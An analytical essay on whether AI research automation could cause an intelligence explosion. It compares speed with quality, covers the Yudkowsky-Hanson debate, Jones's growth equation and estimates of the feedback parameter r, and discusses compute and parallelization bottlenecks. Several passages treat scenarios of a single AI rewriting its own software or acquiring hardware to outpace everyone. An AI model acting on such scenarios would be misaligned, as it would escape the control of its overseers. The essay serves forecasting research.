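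If a chess program that examines every line of play runs a million times as fast, it can look only about four moves further ahead in the same time, two for each player. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so searching to a depth of d moves means examining about 35^d positions, and a million is about 35^3.9.

Speed helps much more with other problems, as the next table shows. It gives the largest problem a mind can finish in a given number of steps, depending on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem.

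| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Largest n in a million steps | Largest n in a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| n (reading n pages, one step each) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| n² (comparing every item with every other) | 1,000 | 31,622 |
| 2^n (trying every setting of n switches) | 19 | 29 |
| 35^n (searching n moves ahead in chess) | 3 | 5 |

A thousandfold gain in speed therefore makes a huge difference to a reader and very little to someone trying every combination.

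A better method changes how quickly the work grows with the number of switches. Suppose a burglar notices that each switch clicks faintly in its correct position. She can then set the switches one at a time, so a hundred switches take at most two hundred tries. At one try per second, she opens the door in under four minutes, long before the machine that tries combinations a million times faster.

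Chess programs can use a method called alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move and still finds a move as good as a full search would. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it has to look at only about the square root of the number of positions in a full search, so it can search about twice as deep with the same amount of computation. If a program can already search eight moves deep, a millionfold speed-up extends the search to about twelve moves, while ideal pruning extends it to about sixteen. The advantage of pruning over the speed-up grows with the depth of the original search.

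Better methods only help when a problem has structure they can exploit. If the switches make no sound and give no other clue, the best anyone can do is try the arrangements, and the world's best mathematician has no advantage over a fast clerk. The arithmetic therefore supports the quality view for problems that get harder steeply as they grow and also have a lot of hidden structure. Mathematics and engineering seem to contain many such problems, since people keep finding shortcuts in them, but nobody knows what share of the remaining problems have shortcuts to find.

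In an essay for the online magazine Edge, Bostrom suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more than extra processing power and memory. He also thought these advantages were harder to predict. We can work out how a thousandfold speed-up will affect a search before anyone builds the machine, but we can't predict when someone will discover a better architecture or algorithm.

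### One quality or many

One difficulty for this view is defining quality. Chalmers concedes that there may be no single property that deserves the name "intelligence", or no way to compare intelligence between systems, but he assumes a measure for convenience.

Hutter does have a measure, which he developed with the computer scientist Shane Legg. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's intelligence is a weighted average of its expected performance in every possible environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, with more weight on simpler environments. The definition is based on what an agent achieves and leaves out how many steps it takes, which shows that quality can mean something other than "fewer steps needed".

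No computer can run the agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI. Real minds have limited computation, so a practical definition has to refer to computational steps. It can fix the number of steps and compare the results. If two systems each write a plan for a hospital in 5,000 steps, doctors can judge which plan is better without knowing how many steps the worse planner would need to catch up, or whether it ever would.

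An average also hides differences between abilities. Suppose one system scores 0.9 at mathematics and 0.1 at negotiation, and another scores 0.5 at both. With equal weights they tie at 0.5, but the first wins by 0.66 to 0.5 if mathematics gets 70 per cent of the weight, and loses by 0.34 to 0.5 if negotiation does. We can rank two systems without choosing weights only if one is at least as good as the other at everything.

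Existing machines have profiles as uneven as this. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which criticizes the habit of placing minds on a single line from less to more intelligent, describes how the futurist Ray Kurzweil ranked "narrow" AI below humans because it can do so few things besides its own task, even though it matches or beats them at that task. Bostrom likewise noted that many machines and animals already outperform people in narrow domains. So quality looks more like a collection of abilities than a single quantity, and a gain in one ability may not carry over to another, including the ability to do AI research. Quality is still separate from speed, since running the first system faster would not improve its plan for a negotiation.

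Even a single ability can seem to explode or level off depending on the scale. Hutter gives the example of a chess program whose playing strength I rises towards 1, which represents perfect play, and levels off. If we measure the same program by 1/(1 − I), its score goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 as I goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, and becomes infinite at perfect play. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but he allows that a tiny advantage could decide a close competition, as a split second does in some sports.

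Hutter's example of noughts and crosses raises the possibility that quality has a ceiling. A child can learn to play the game perfectly, and after that no opponent can be smarter, only quicker. If humans were already close to the best possible thinking, better minds would differ from us mainly in speed and knowledge, and the quality view would have little practical importance. Hutter doubts that we are so near the top but says he cannot rule it out. Chess is a reason to share his doubt, because grandmasters had centuries to perfect their play and programs now beat them easily.

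### Whether quality is only uneven speed

A defender of speed can accept all this and still say that quality is a kind of speed. Since a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation, a worse mind could eventually solve anything a better one can, but in more steps. The burglar who hears the click solves the hundred-switch problem in two hundred tries instead of 2^100, so we might call her about 6 × 10^27 times as fast at that problem. Similarly, the person who identifies a tune with a catalogue is slow at identifying tunes. On this account, a gain in quality is a very large gain in speed on some tasks and none on others.

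Speed and quality can be hard to tell apart from the outside. If a program improves its answers under a fixed deadline, an observer who sees only the answers cannot know whether it has a better method or a faster chip. Hutter also asks whether a program that gives the same answers with less computation has become more intelligent, and concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is not easy to draw.

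However, no single speed-up can replace the better method, because a slightly longer row of switches makes the old method too slow again. With ten more switches, the burglar needs only twenty more tries, while the advantage that the objection calls speed grows about 930-fold. Even if we call both kinds of improvement speed, we still need another word to distinguish them, because a faster clock shortens the thinking part of every task by the same factor, while a better method may cut one task from 40 million years to four minutes and leave most others unchanged.

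Searching until something works also requires a way to recognise success. The door opens when the switches are right, and a proof checker accepts a valid proof, but there is no comparable signal that somebody has found the right research question or the fairest constitution. Given an enormous amount of time, a mind with poor judgement could produce every possible constitution and still pick a bad one. Extra speed would only make it choose badly sooner, unless it could also use the time to improve its judgement.

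Hutter raises a more practical doubt when he asks whether progress in AI has come mainly from hardware. If it has, faster machines seem to have produced better thinking. They can do this by allowing a larger training run, which produces different weights and therefore a different F. The same-states argument applies to a finished mind running on a faster chip, so it doesn't rule out using faster chips to train a better mind.

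Whether speed or quality matters more depends on the job. Suppose a better model needs a third as many steps as a weaker one, but the weaker one runs five times as fast. If both reach a good answer, the weaker model finishes first. On a harder job, where the better model needs only a thousandth as many steps, it finishes in one two-hundredth of the time. If the weaker model settles on a wrong answer and stops, its extra speed doesn't help.

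## The view that the feedback loop matters most

An AI company can use a faster or better model to serve its customers or to build the next model. Some researchers think the second use will decide how far machine intelligence grows. In their view, how much further improvement the first gain leads to matters much more than whether that gain is in speed or in quality.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". More computing power, faster computers or better algorithms yield more mental work, and some of that work can go into building larger, faster or better-designed minds. How much further improvement this would produce is an open question.

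### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a chip can carry out. An optimising compiler also rearranges the instructions so that the program runs faster without changing its results. Since a compiler is a program too, it can compile its own source code.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their 2008 blog posts on whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson, an economist, doubted that it could. In one post, Yudkowsky supposes that an optimising compiler run on its own source code makes itself 50 per cent faster, "but only once".

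To see why it stops, suppose the old compiler needs sixty minutes to compile its own code and the new one needs forty. The new compiler runs faster but applies the same optimisations, so when it compiles the same source code again, it produces an exact copy of itself, twenty minutes sooner than the old one would have, and further rounds change nothing. The hard part is thinking of an optimisation that the compiler lacks, and running faster doesn't help it do that.

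Yudkowsky used the compiler to explain what happened to Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, including at designing computers. His team later demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson had offered Engelbart's team as the closest real case of a group that tried to pull ahead of the world by improving its own tools.

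Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools helped with the wrong part of the work. Cutting and pasting is much easier than retyping a page, but most of the effort in writing goes into finding good sentences and good arguments. If Engelbart overestimated the share of effort spent on typing and retyping by a factor of ten, an expected improvement of 20 per cent would really be 2 per cent.

Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. He also asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to the mind, when many inventions have made other inventions easier. Yudkowsky answered that overall productivity is the wrong measure, because the only gains that count are those that go into better tools for making tools. This answers the first question well, but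 Yudkowsky partly conceded the second. A computer mouse helps people build computers a little, so it differs from a self-improving AI in how strong the feedback is. Neither man had measured that strength.

### How much of each gain comes back

Suppose that each unit of improvement leads to k units of further improvement. A first gain of 10 leads to a gain of 10k, then 10k², and so on. If k is below 1, the gains total 10/(1 − k). With k at one half the total is 20, as in the series that starts at 100, rises to 110 and never passes 120. With k at 0.9 the total is 100. With k at 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

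Yudkowsky took the letter k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the reactor down after twenty-eight minutes, by which time it had grown about sixteen-thousandfold. Each doubling took two minutes only because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had brought k to 1.0006 alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

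As Yudkowsky stresses, uranium is not evidence about AI. Fermi understood uranium atoms well enough to calculate in advance when his reactor would pass the threshold, but nobody understands thinking that well. The reactor shows only that a small difference in k near 1 can have an enormous effect, and that the time each round takes also matters.

Yudkowsky describes what each case might look like for AI. If k is below 1, the easy discoveries have already been made, and even millions of copies of a mathematician as good as John von Neumann achieve little more than one would. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. If k is far above 1 and the rounds are short, a single AI can rewrite its own software or get more hardware, and quickly outpace everyone else.

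His main evidence for the last case is human evolution, which did not need exponentially more time for each step towards a better brain. He adds that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from farming or science in larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could. The evolutionary evidence is some reason to think that each better mind left further improvements within reach. But natural selection and engineering search in very different ways, so it is weak evidence of how large k would be for an AI.

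### How speed, quality and the loop feed one another

The compiler fails because its gain in speed does not turn into the ability to find new gains. Other gains may do better.

| Direction | How the gain carries over | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed to quality | More steps before a deadline, or a larger training run in the same time | A method that gains nothing from extra steps |
| Quality to speed | A better researcher finds a cheaper algorithm | No cheaper algorithm exists |
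| Speed to the loop | Each round of research takes less time | Each round has to wait for experiments |
| Quality to the loop | Each round finds larger improvements | The new abilities are of no use in AI research |
| The loop to speed | The next system needs less computation, so it can run faster or in more copies | The company spends the saving on a larger model |
| The loop to quality | The company trains a better model with the computation it saved | Further improvements become too hard to find |

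The last two rows are alternative uses of the same saving. Willison quotes a passage on Anthropic's "compute multipliers", improvements that make training more efficient. With a fourfold multiplier, the company can use 25 units of computation to train a model that used to need 100, or use the full 100 to train one that would have needed 400. Eth and Davidson write in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that OpenAI mostly took the first option when it replaced GPT-3.5 with the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the second when it moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

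### When growth speeds up

Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies, which together write two papers a month.

If the next doubling needs three times as many papers, the two copies have to write six, which takes them three months. The doubling after that needs eighteen papers, which takes four copies four and a half months. Progress slows down, although the number of researchers keeps doubling. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.125, and the total never passes eight months. Because the number of researchers doubles each time, progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

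Economists have an equation for this contest between more researchers and harder problems. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI research, the symbols have these meanings:

- A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much mental work it gets out of a given amount of computation. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises.
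- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ, as in the comparison of the three companies, measures how much extra researchers add. With λ at 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve by about a quarter.
- δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

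Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of growth:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as A rises. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computation C. Research labour is then computation times efficiency, L = C × A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

When A doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

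If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, then r is 1.25 and each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, take about seven and a half months, and by then the doubling time has halved. The total time for all further doublings stays under fifteen months, counting from the start, so mathematically A becomes infinite within that time.

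If we swap the values, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last. The first ten doublings now take about fourteen months, and the doubling time has doubled by the end.

These figures cast doubt on a well-known claim of Yudkowsky's. According to a LessWrong summary of his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process that can improve other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or "FOOM", and was extremely unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace. He is right that steady exponential growth would be a coincidence in this equation, since λ and β would have to be exactly equal. But if they are close, a thousandfold gain takes seven and a half months in one case and fourteen in the other, and the two cases would be hard to tell apart during the first few doublings.

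Whether A becomes infinite at a finite date also depends on the form of the equation. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord considers researchers who help one another slightly, so that each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number. The rate of growth dA/dt is then proportional to A log A, so A outgrows every exponential but remains finite at every future date.

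### Estimating r

Jones's equation also suggests how to estimate r before AI does all the research. If human researchers have kept A growing at a steady rate, their number must have risen just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems. r is then the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles three times while cumulative effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

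The Forethought report collects estimates of this kind, most of them from the research organisation Epoch AI. For image recognition, Epoch compared the computation needed to train a system to a fixed standard with the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other fields, its central estimates ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. Eth and Davidson's rough figure for algorithms in general is 4, because a typical algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year while the supply of programmers grew by about 7 per cent.

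Eth and Davidson guess that r is now between 1 and 4, after allowing for gains that these studies miss, such as better scaffolds and new capabilities. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop in which hardware stays fixed, because past researchers had more and more computation for their experiments.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make the adjustments one at a time.

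| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Start from training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count the better models that efficient training makes possible | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training, such as scaffolds | 4 |
| Allow for experiments with no growth in computation | 3 |
| Allow for research at a single scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

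The final figure is close to the starting one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Some of these adjustments rest on very little evidence. The doubling in the second row is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. If better models brought no benefit beyond the gain in efficiency, the same calculation would give about 0.6, well below the threshold.

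Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty with a range from a third of the central figure to three times it, or 0.4 to 3.6. They spread probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58 per cent of it above 1. They therefore conclude that there is about a 60 per cent chance that progress will accelerate, at least at first.

### How large the jump would be

Even if r is above 1, it cannot stay there forever, because there is a limit to how much software can achieve on given hardware. Davidson and Houlden assume that software could improve by another six to sixteen factors of ten after AI takes over AI research. In their model, r falls steadily as software approaches that limit and is zero once software reaches it.

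Davidson and Houlden also estimate how much faster research would go on the first day, imagining a company that replaces each researcher with thirty equally capable AI copies, each thinking thirty times as fast. With λ at 0.6 and half of software progress due to labour, the thirty copies make research 2.8 times as fast and the thirtyfold speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined factor of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers gave factors from 10 to 28, but they chose a cautious median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

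They then ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60 per cent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year, and in about 20 per cent at least ten years did. A year of AI progress here means a year of recent gains from hardware and software combined. Since they credit software with half of those gains and hold hardware fixed, three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress.

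The first of these results depends less on the feedback loop than one might expect. If research became eight times as fast on the first day and stayed at that pace, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress overall. That passes the three-year mark without any further acceleration. With every parameter at its median value, the pace in the model rises only about a sixth above its starting level before the approaching ceiling slows it.

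The loop matters much more for the extreme results. A steady eightfold speed-up cannot deliver ten years of progress in one year. That requires a much larger initial jump, or an r that stays well above 1 for a long time. Davidson and Houlden think r could stay that high if the ceiling is more than ten orders of magnitude away. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require a completely new approach to AI.

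A loop below the threshold could also produce rapid progress for a while. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year.

Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. They are least sure of the distance to the ceiling. Their model also leaves out how an AI would improve software and relies instead on past trends in how much research each doubling took.

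### Whether the data can bear the estimates

Ho and Whitfill, who work at Epoch AI, doubt that anyone can estimate r reliably from the existing data, partly because research effort is hard to measure. They estimated r for language models by counting published papers on language processing, and their central estimate was above 1. But language models also rely heavily on ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", which let information skip over layers of a network and came largely from work on image recognition. The count leaves out the effort behind that idea, but adding every paper on image recognition would include a lot of irrelevant work.

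Ho and Whitfill tried another measure, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computation between 2022 and 2025. If we put their figures into the formula, r comes to about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI. Including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and so raise r. Each method therefore has a flaw about as large as the difference between an r just below 1 and an r well above it.

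Progress is also difficult to measure. The only figure available for language models is an average growth rate for software efficiency, so Ho and Whitfill have to assume that the rate has been constant. They suspect that progress may have accelerated when companies began to train models that reason at length before answering.

The largest disagreement is over computation for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computation and one third on researchers. If extra labour can partly make up for a lack of computation, this split implies that r should be only a third as large when computation is fixed, and all their estimates then fall below 1.

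Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter for the same reason. They argue that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies can't run many more of these experiments today than in the past, because the biggest runs have grown along with the supply of chips. If they had cut r by two thirds instead, they would have ended with a value of about 0.5. A range of the same width around that figure would put the chance of acceleration at about one in five instead of three in five. So whether the loop is more likely to speed up or slow down depends on a single adjustment that nobody has measured directly.

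Ho and Whitfill also think that Jones's equation may be the wrong tool. It describes economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, while an automated laboratory might increase its research labour a thousandfold within a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. With enough researchers, it allows any amount of progress in five minutes, although no experiment could finish in that time. Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments that test the loop directly, such as randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software.

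I find no estimate of r that avoids these problems.

### An explosion of labour

Even if we knew r exactly, we might not be able to answer the question Good asked. In the derivation above, A is efficiency, so when it doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but each is no better than before. Ord objects that this is a model of an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", and not really of an intelligence explosion.

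Efficiency is at least easier to measure than intelligence. Ord treats the result as a rough lower bound, since AI researchers could also try to make themselves more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more. This is reasonable as long as extra copies remain useful. If the next advance needs an idea that researchers of this quality would never have, a billion of them might get no further than a thousand, and the model would overstate progress.

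Davidson and Houlden try to include quality by converting it into copies. If a better model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling of software. This works for small improvements that researchers could have matched with more staff, but it fails when no number of copies could match the better model. Ho and Whitfill suggest, for example, that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would have little effect on the world.

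Accounting properly for intelligence could raise or lower the estimates of r. A researcher who is twice as smart may accomplish far more than two ordinary ones, which would raise r. But the intelligence of AI systems has plausibly grown more slowly than their efficiency, which would lower r.

### Fast progress and amplified progress

The condition that λ is greater than β does not depend on δ or C. If a company hires more productive researchers or buys more chips, A grows faster at every level. But a loop that was going to slow down still slows down, because each doubling of A has the same effect on the growth rate as before.

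Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives this result from a more general model, in which an improvement takes time to come back as better research. He defines a reproduction number, much like the number of people whom each patient infects in an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here *a* is how much an advance in AI could raise the productivity of later research, *χ* is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and *σ* is how much harder the advance makes further progress. Gains grow from one round to the next if *R* is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. If we measure capability by the logarithm of *A* and ignore the delay, Jones's equation becomes a special case in which *R* equals *r*.

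Suppose that an advance could raise research productivity by 8 per cent, and that three quarters of this gain reaches the next system, which leaves 6 per cent. If the advance also makes further progress 10 per cent harder, R is 0.6. If the company then doubles its research budget, advances come faster, but each one still raises productivity by 6 per cent and makes further progress 10 per cent harder, so R is still 0.6. To raise R above 1, the company would have to find advances that help research more, put a larger share of each gain to use, or open up a field where progress is easier.

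Rapid progress is therefore not evidence of an amplifying loop. A laboratory that buys many more chips every year can improve its models very quickly with R well below 1, while another laboratory's R may have passed 1 without its progress looking unusual. Similarly, the twentyfold speed-up that Greenblatt and Lifland expect from AutomatedCorp is not evidence that each gain will lead to a larger one.

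The base rate and the loop may be less separate in practice. Burtsev notes that χ can depend on how much research a company does. If its AI systems propose ten times as many changes and the same few people have to check them, a smaller share of those changes will reach the next model, so R falls just as progress seems to be speeding up. R also falls as easy improvements run out, so a loop can amplify gains for a while and then stop.

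Burtsev's model also bears on Hanson's doubt that a small group could outpace the rest of the world. Hanson argued that most tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains 0.4 from the other's advances through published papers or staff who change jobs, the two together have an R of 1.1. Gains then grow across the industry, although neither company could sustain them by itself. This would be a self-amplifying loop without the lone runaway AI of Yudkowsky's scenario.

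An R above 1 does not guarantee fast growth either. However much research a company does in each round, a gain can grow by at most a factor of R per round. If R is 1.2 and it takes six months to turn an improvement into a new system, the gain grows by at most 44 per cent a year. Similarly, Ord finds that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per round shrinks towards zero.

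## The view that outside limits set the pace

Some researchers believe that much of AI research consists of waiting that faster thinking can't shorten. Training runs take weeks, chip factories take years to build, and nobody can learn from an experiment before it finishes. If these researchers are right, faster or better AI systems doing research would soon spend most of their time waiting, and improving them further would do little to speed up progress.

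### Amdahl's law

Suppose a team's 100-day project consists of 30 days waiting for experiments and 70 days of work that needs thought, such as choosing ideas, writing code and interpreting results. If the team starts to think fifty times as fast, the 70 days shrink to 1.4, but the experiments still take 30. The project then takes 31.4 days, which is about 3.2 times as fast. If thinking took no time at all, the project would still take 30 days, a speed-up of about 3.3 times.

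This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a fraction f of the work goes S times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

and however large S becomes, the speed-up stays below 1/(1 − f). When f is 40 per cent, doing that part ninety times as fast makes the whole only about 65 per cent faster.

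Duraisamy concedes this is simplistic, since it assumes the proportions stay the same. A better researcher might change them. If the fast team also chose its experiments so well that it needed only half as many, the project would take 15 days of waiting and 1.4 of thought, 6.1 times as fast as the original. For a team that already thinks fifty times as fast as people do, unlimited extra speed would raise its pace by 5 per cent, while halving the experiments would nearly double it. Amdahl's law is therefore a much better argument against relying on speed than against relying on quality.

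Besides experiments, Cunningham and colleagues consider other possible obstacles, including shortages of human labour, of computation for running AI researchers, and of computation for training new models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on labour, using a model in which AI can do some research tasks and only people can do the rest. In this model, more efficient AI gets more research out of each chip, but the human tasks still limit the total. At any fixed level of capability, there is therefore a ceiling on research that adding chips cannot raise. More capable AI takes over some of the human tasks.

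### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Each chose a past project that had lasted at least a month. The interviewer then asked how long it would have taken if the company had thirty AI copies of every employee, each with the same skills but thinking thirty times as fast. In this scenario, computation for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would have extra chips to run on.

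| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Time needed for a given amount of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent faster | 3 years of progress in 2 years; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years of progress in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years of progress in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years of progress in 0.3 years; 10 in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years of progress in 1 year; 10 in 1 or 2 |

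The company in this scenario has 900 times as much labour as before, but nobody expected anything close to 900 times the progress. Most of the researchers thought the running time of experiments would be the main obstacle. One said experiments were already waiting for chips, so more thought would not help much.

We can use Amdahl's law to estimate from the researchers' answers how much of their past project time was spent waiting. If we ignore the extra copies and count only the thirtyfold speed, the answers imply that waiting took up about two thirds of the first researcher's project and only about 7 per cent of the fourth's. These two may disagree less about AI than about how much time they used to spend waiting, which a company could check in its own records.

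They also disagree about what happens later. The fourth researcher expects the first three years of progress to come ten times as fast, but ten years of progress to come only about three times as fast. The fifth expects the speed-up to grow over the same period. One interviewee thought that once the company had used the readily available advances, returns would diminish without more computation. Another expected a new paradigm comparable to the transformer (the design behind current language models) within three to ten years, and thought abundant labour would bring it much sooner.

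When the interviewer asked how the copies could get more out of scarce chips, the answers varied even more. Estimates of the gain ran from 5 per cent to fivefold for experiments that never had bugs, and from 5 per cent to tenfold for running experiments on a smaller scale wherever possible. Small experiments can mislead, however. One researcher cited training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tested the method only on the smaller models might have abandoned it.

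Forethought found these five people through its own contacts and warns that they probably represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Nobody has worked at a company like the one they had to imagine, so their answers are informed guesses. The answers are still useful because even the optimists expected most of the extra labour to be wasted.

### Whether thought can replace experiments

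People who expect a fast feedback loop answer these worries by arguing that a cleverer researcher needs fewer experiments. She notices a bug before starting the run, stops a failing run on the first day, and picks the test that will distinguish two theories. But she still has to run some experiments.

How far this answer goes depends on how easily research labour can replace computation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure this with a standard formula from economics:

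F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the total research effort, K is the computation available for research, L is labour, and γ is the weight on computation. The important quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. We can see its effect by setting γ to 0.3, holding K at 1 and raising L from 1 to 50.

| σ | Research effort with 50 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
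|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 15 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 30 | No limit |

At a σ of 0.5, the formula is exactly Amdahl's law, and the second row repeats the example of the team that spent 30 per cent of its time waiting. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, also finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. These correspond roughly to 1 − γ, L and σ in this formula.

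If σ is above 1, the growth condition from the feedback-loop view determines whether progress accelerates. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort. Growth could then keep accelerating only if better software made further ideas so much easier to find that even a fixed staff of human researchers would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

They estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computation became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using much more computation per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimate σ at 2.58, which makes labour and computation good substitutes.

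They then count experiments instead of computation. If the most important experiments grow along with the biggest models, as Davidson and Houlden argue, research depends on how many such experiments a company can afford, not on how much computation it has. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimate of σ is now −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

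Both estimates are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong". The first estimate falls to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when they calculate the price of computation another way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the broader problem that labour and computation grew together, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have been possible only because they had more chips.

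So the choice between the two models depends mostly on whether important ideas need testing at close to full scale, and the five interviewees also disagreed about that.

### Dividing the work

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results. The argument starts from a difference between research and baking. Twice as many bakers with twice as many ovens can bake twice as much bread, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm.

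Like Ho and Whitfill, Trammell objects that Jones's equation sets no limit on parallel work. He imagines a factory where robots build robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. If they had an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, and the factory could use more engineers.

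Trammell calls the simulator a "parallelization technology", his term for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time. Another example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, progress depends on either the supply of researchers or the ability to use them together, whichever is scarcer. He thinks that researchers have usually been scarcer, which is why economists could leave the other factor out. Automated research could reverse this by adding researchers much faster than anyone learns to organise them. He distinguishes three cases:

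- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual models still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

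An r above 1 is therefore still necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs, but it is no longer enough. Trammell says researchers have barely studied the additional factor. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The results would show when additional agents begin to duplicate each other's work.

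AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge and share their code and notes without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this but points out that there would still be a limit. Copies also have the same blind spots. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

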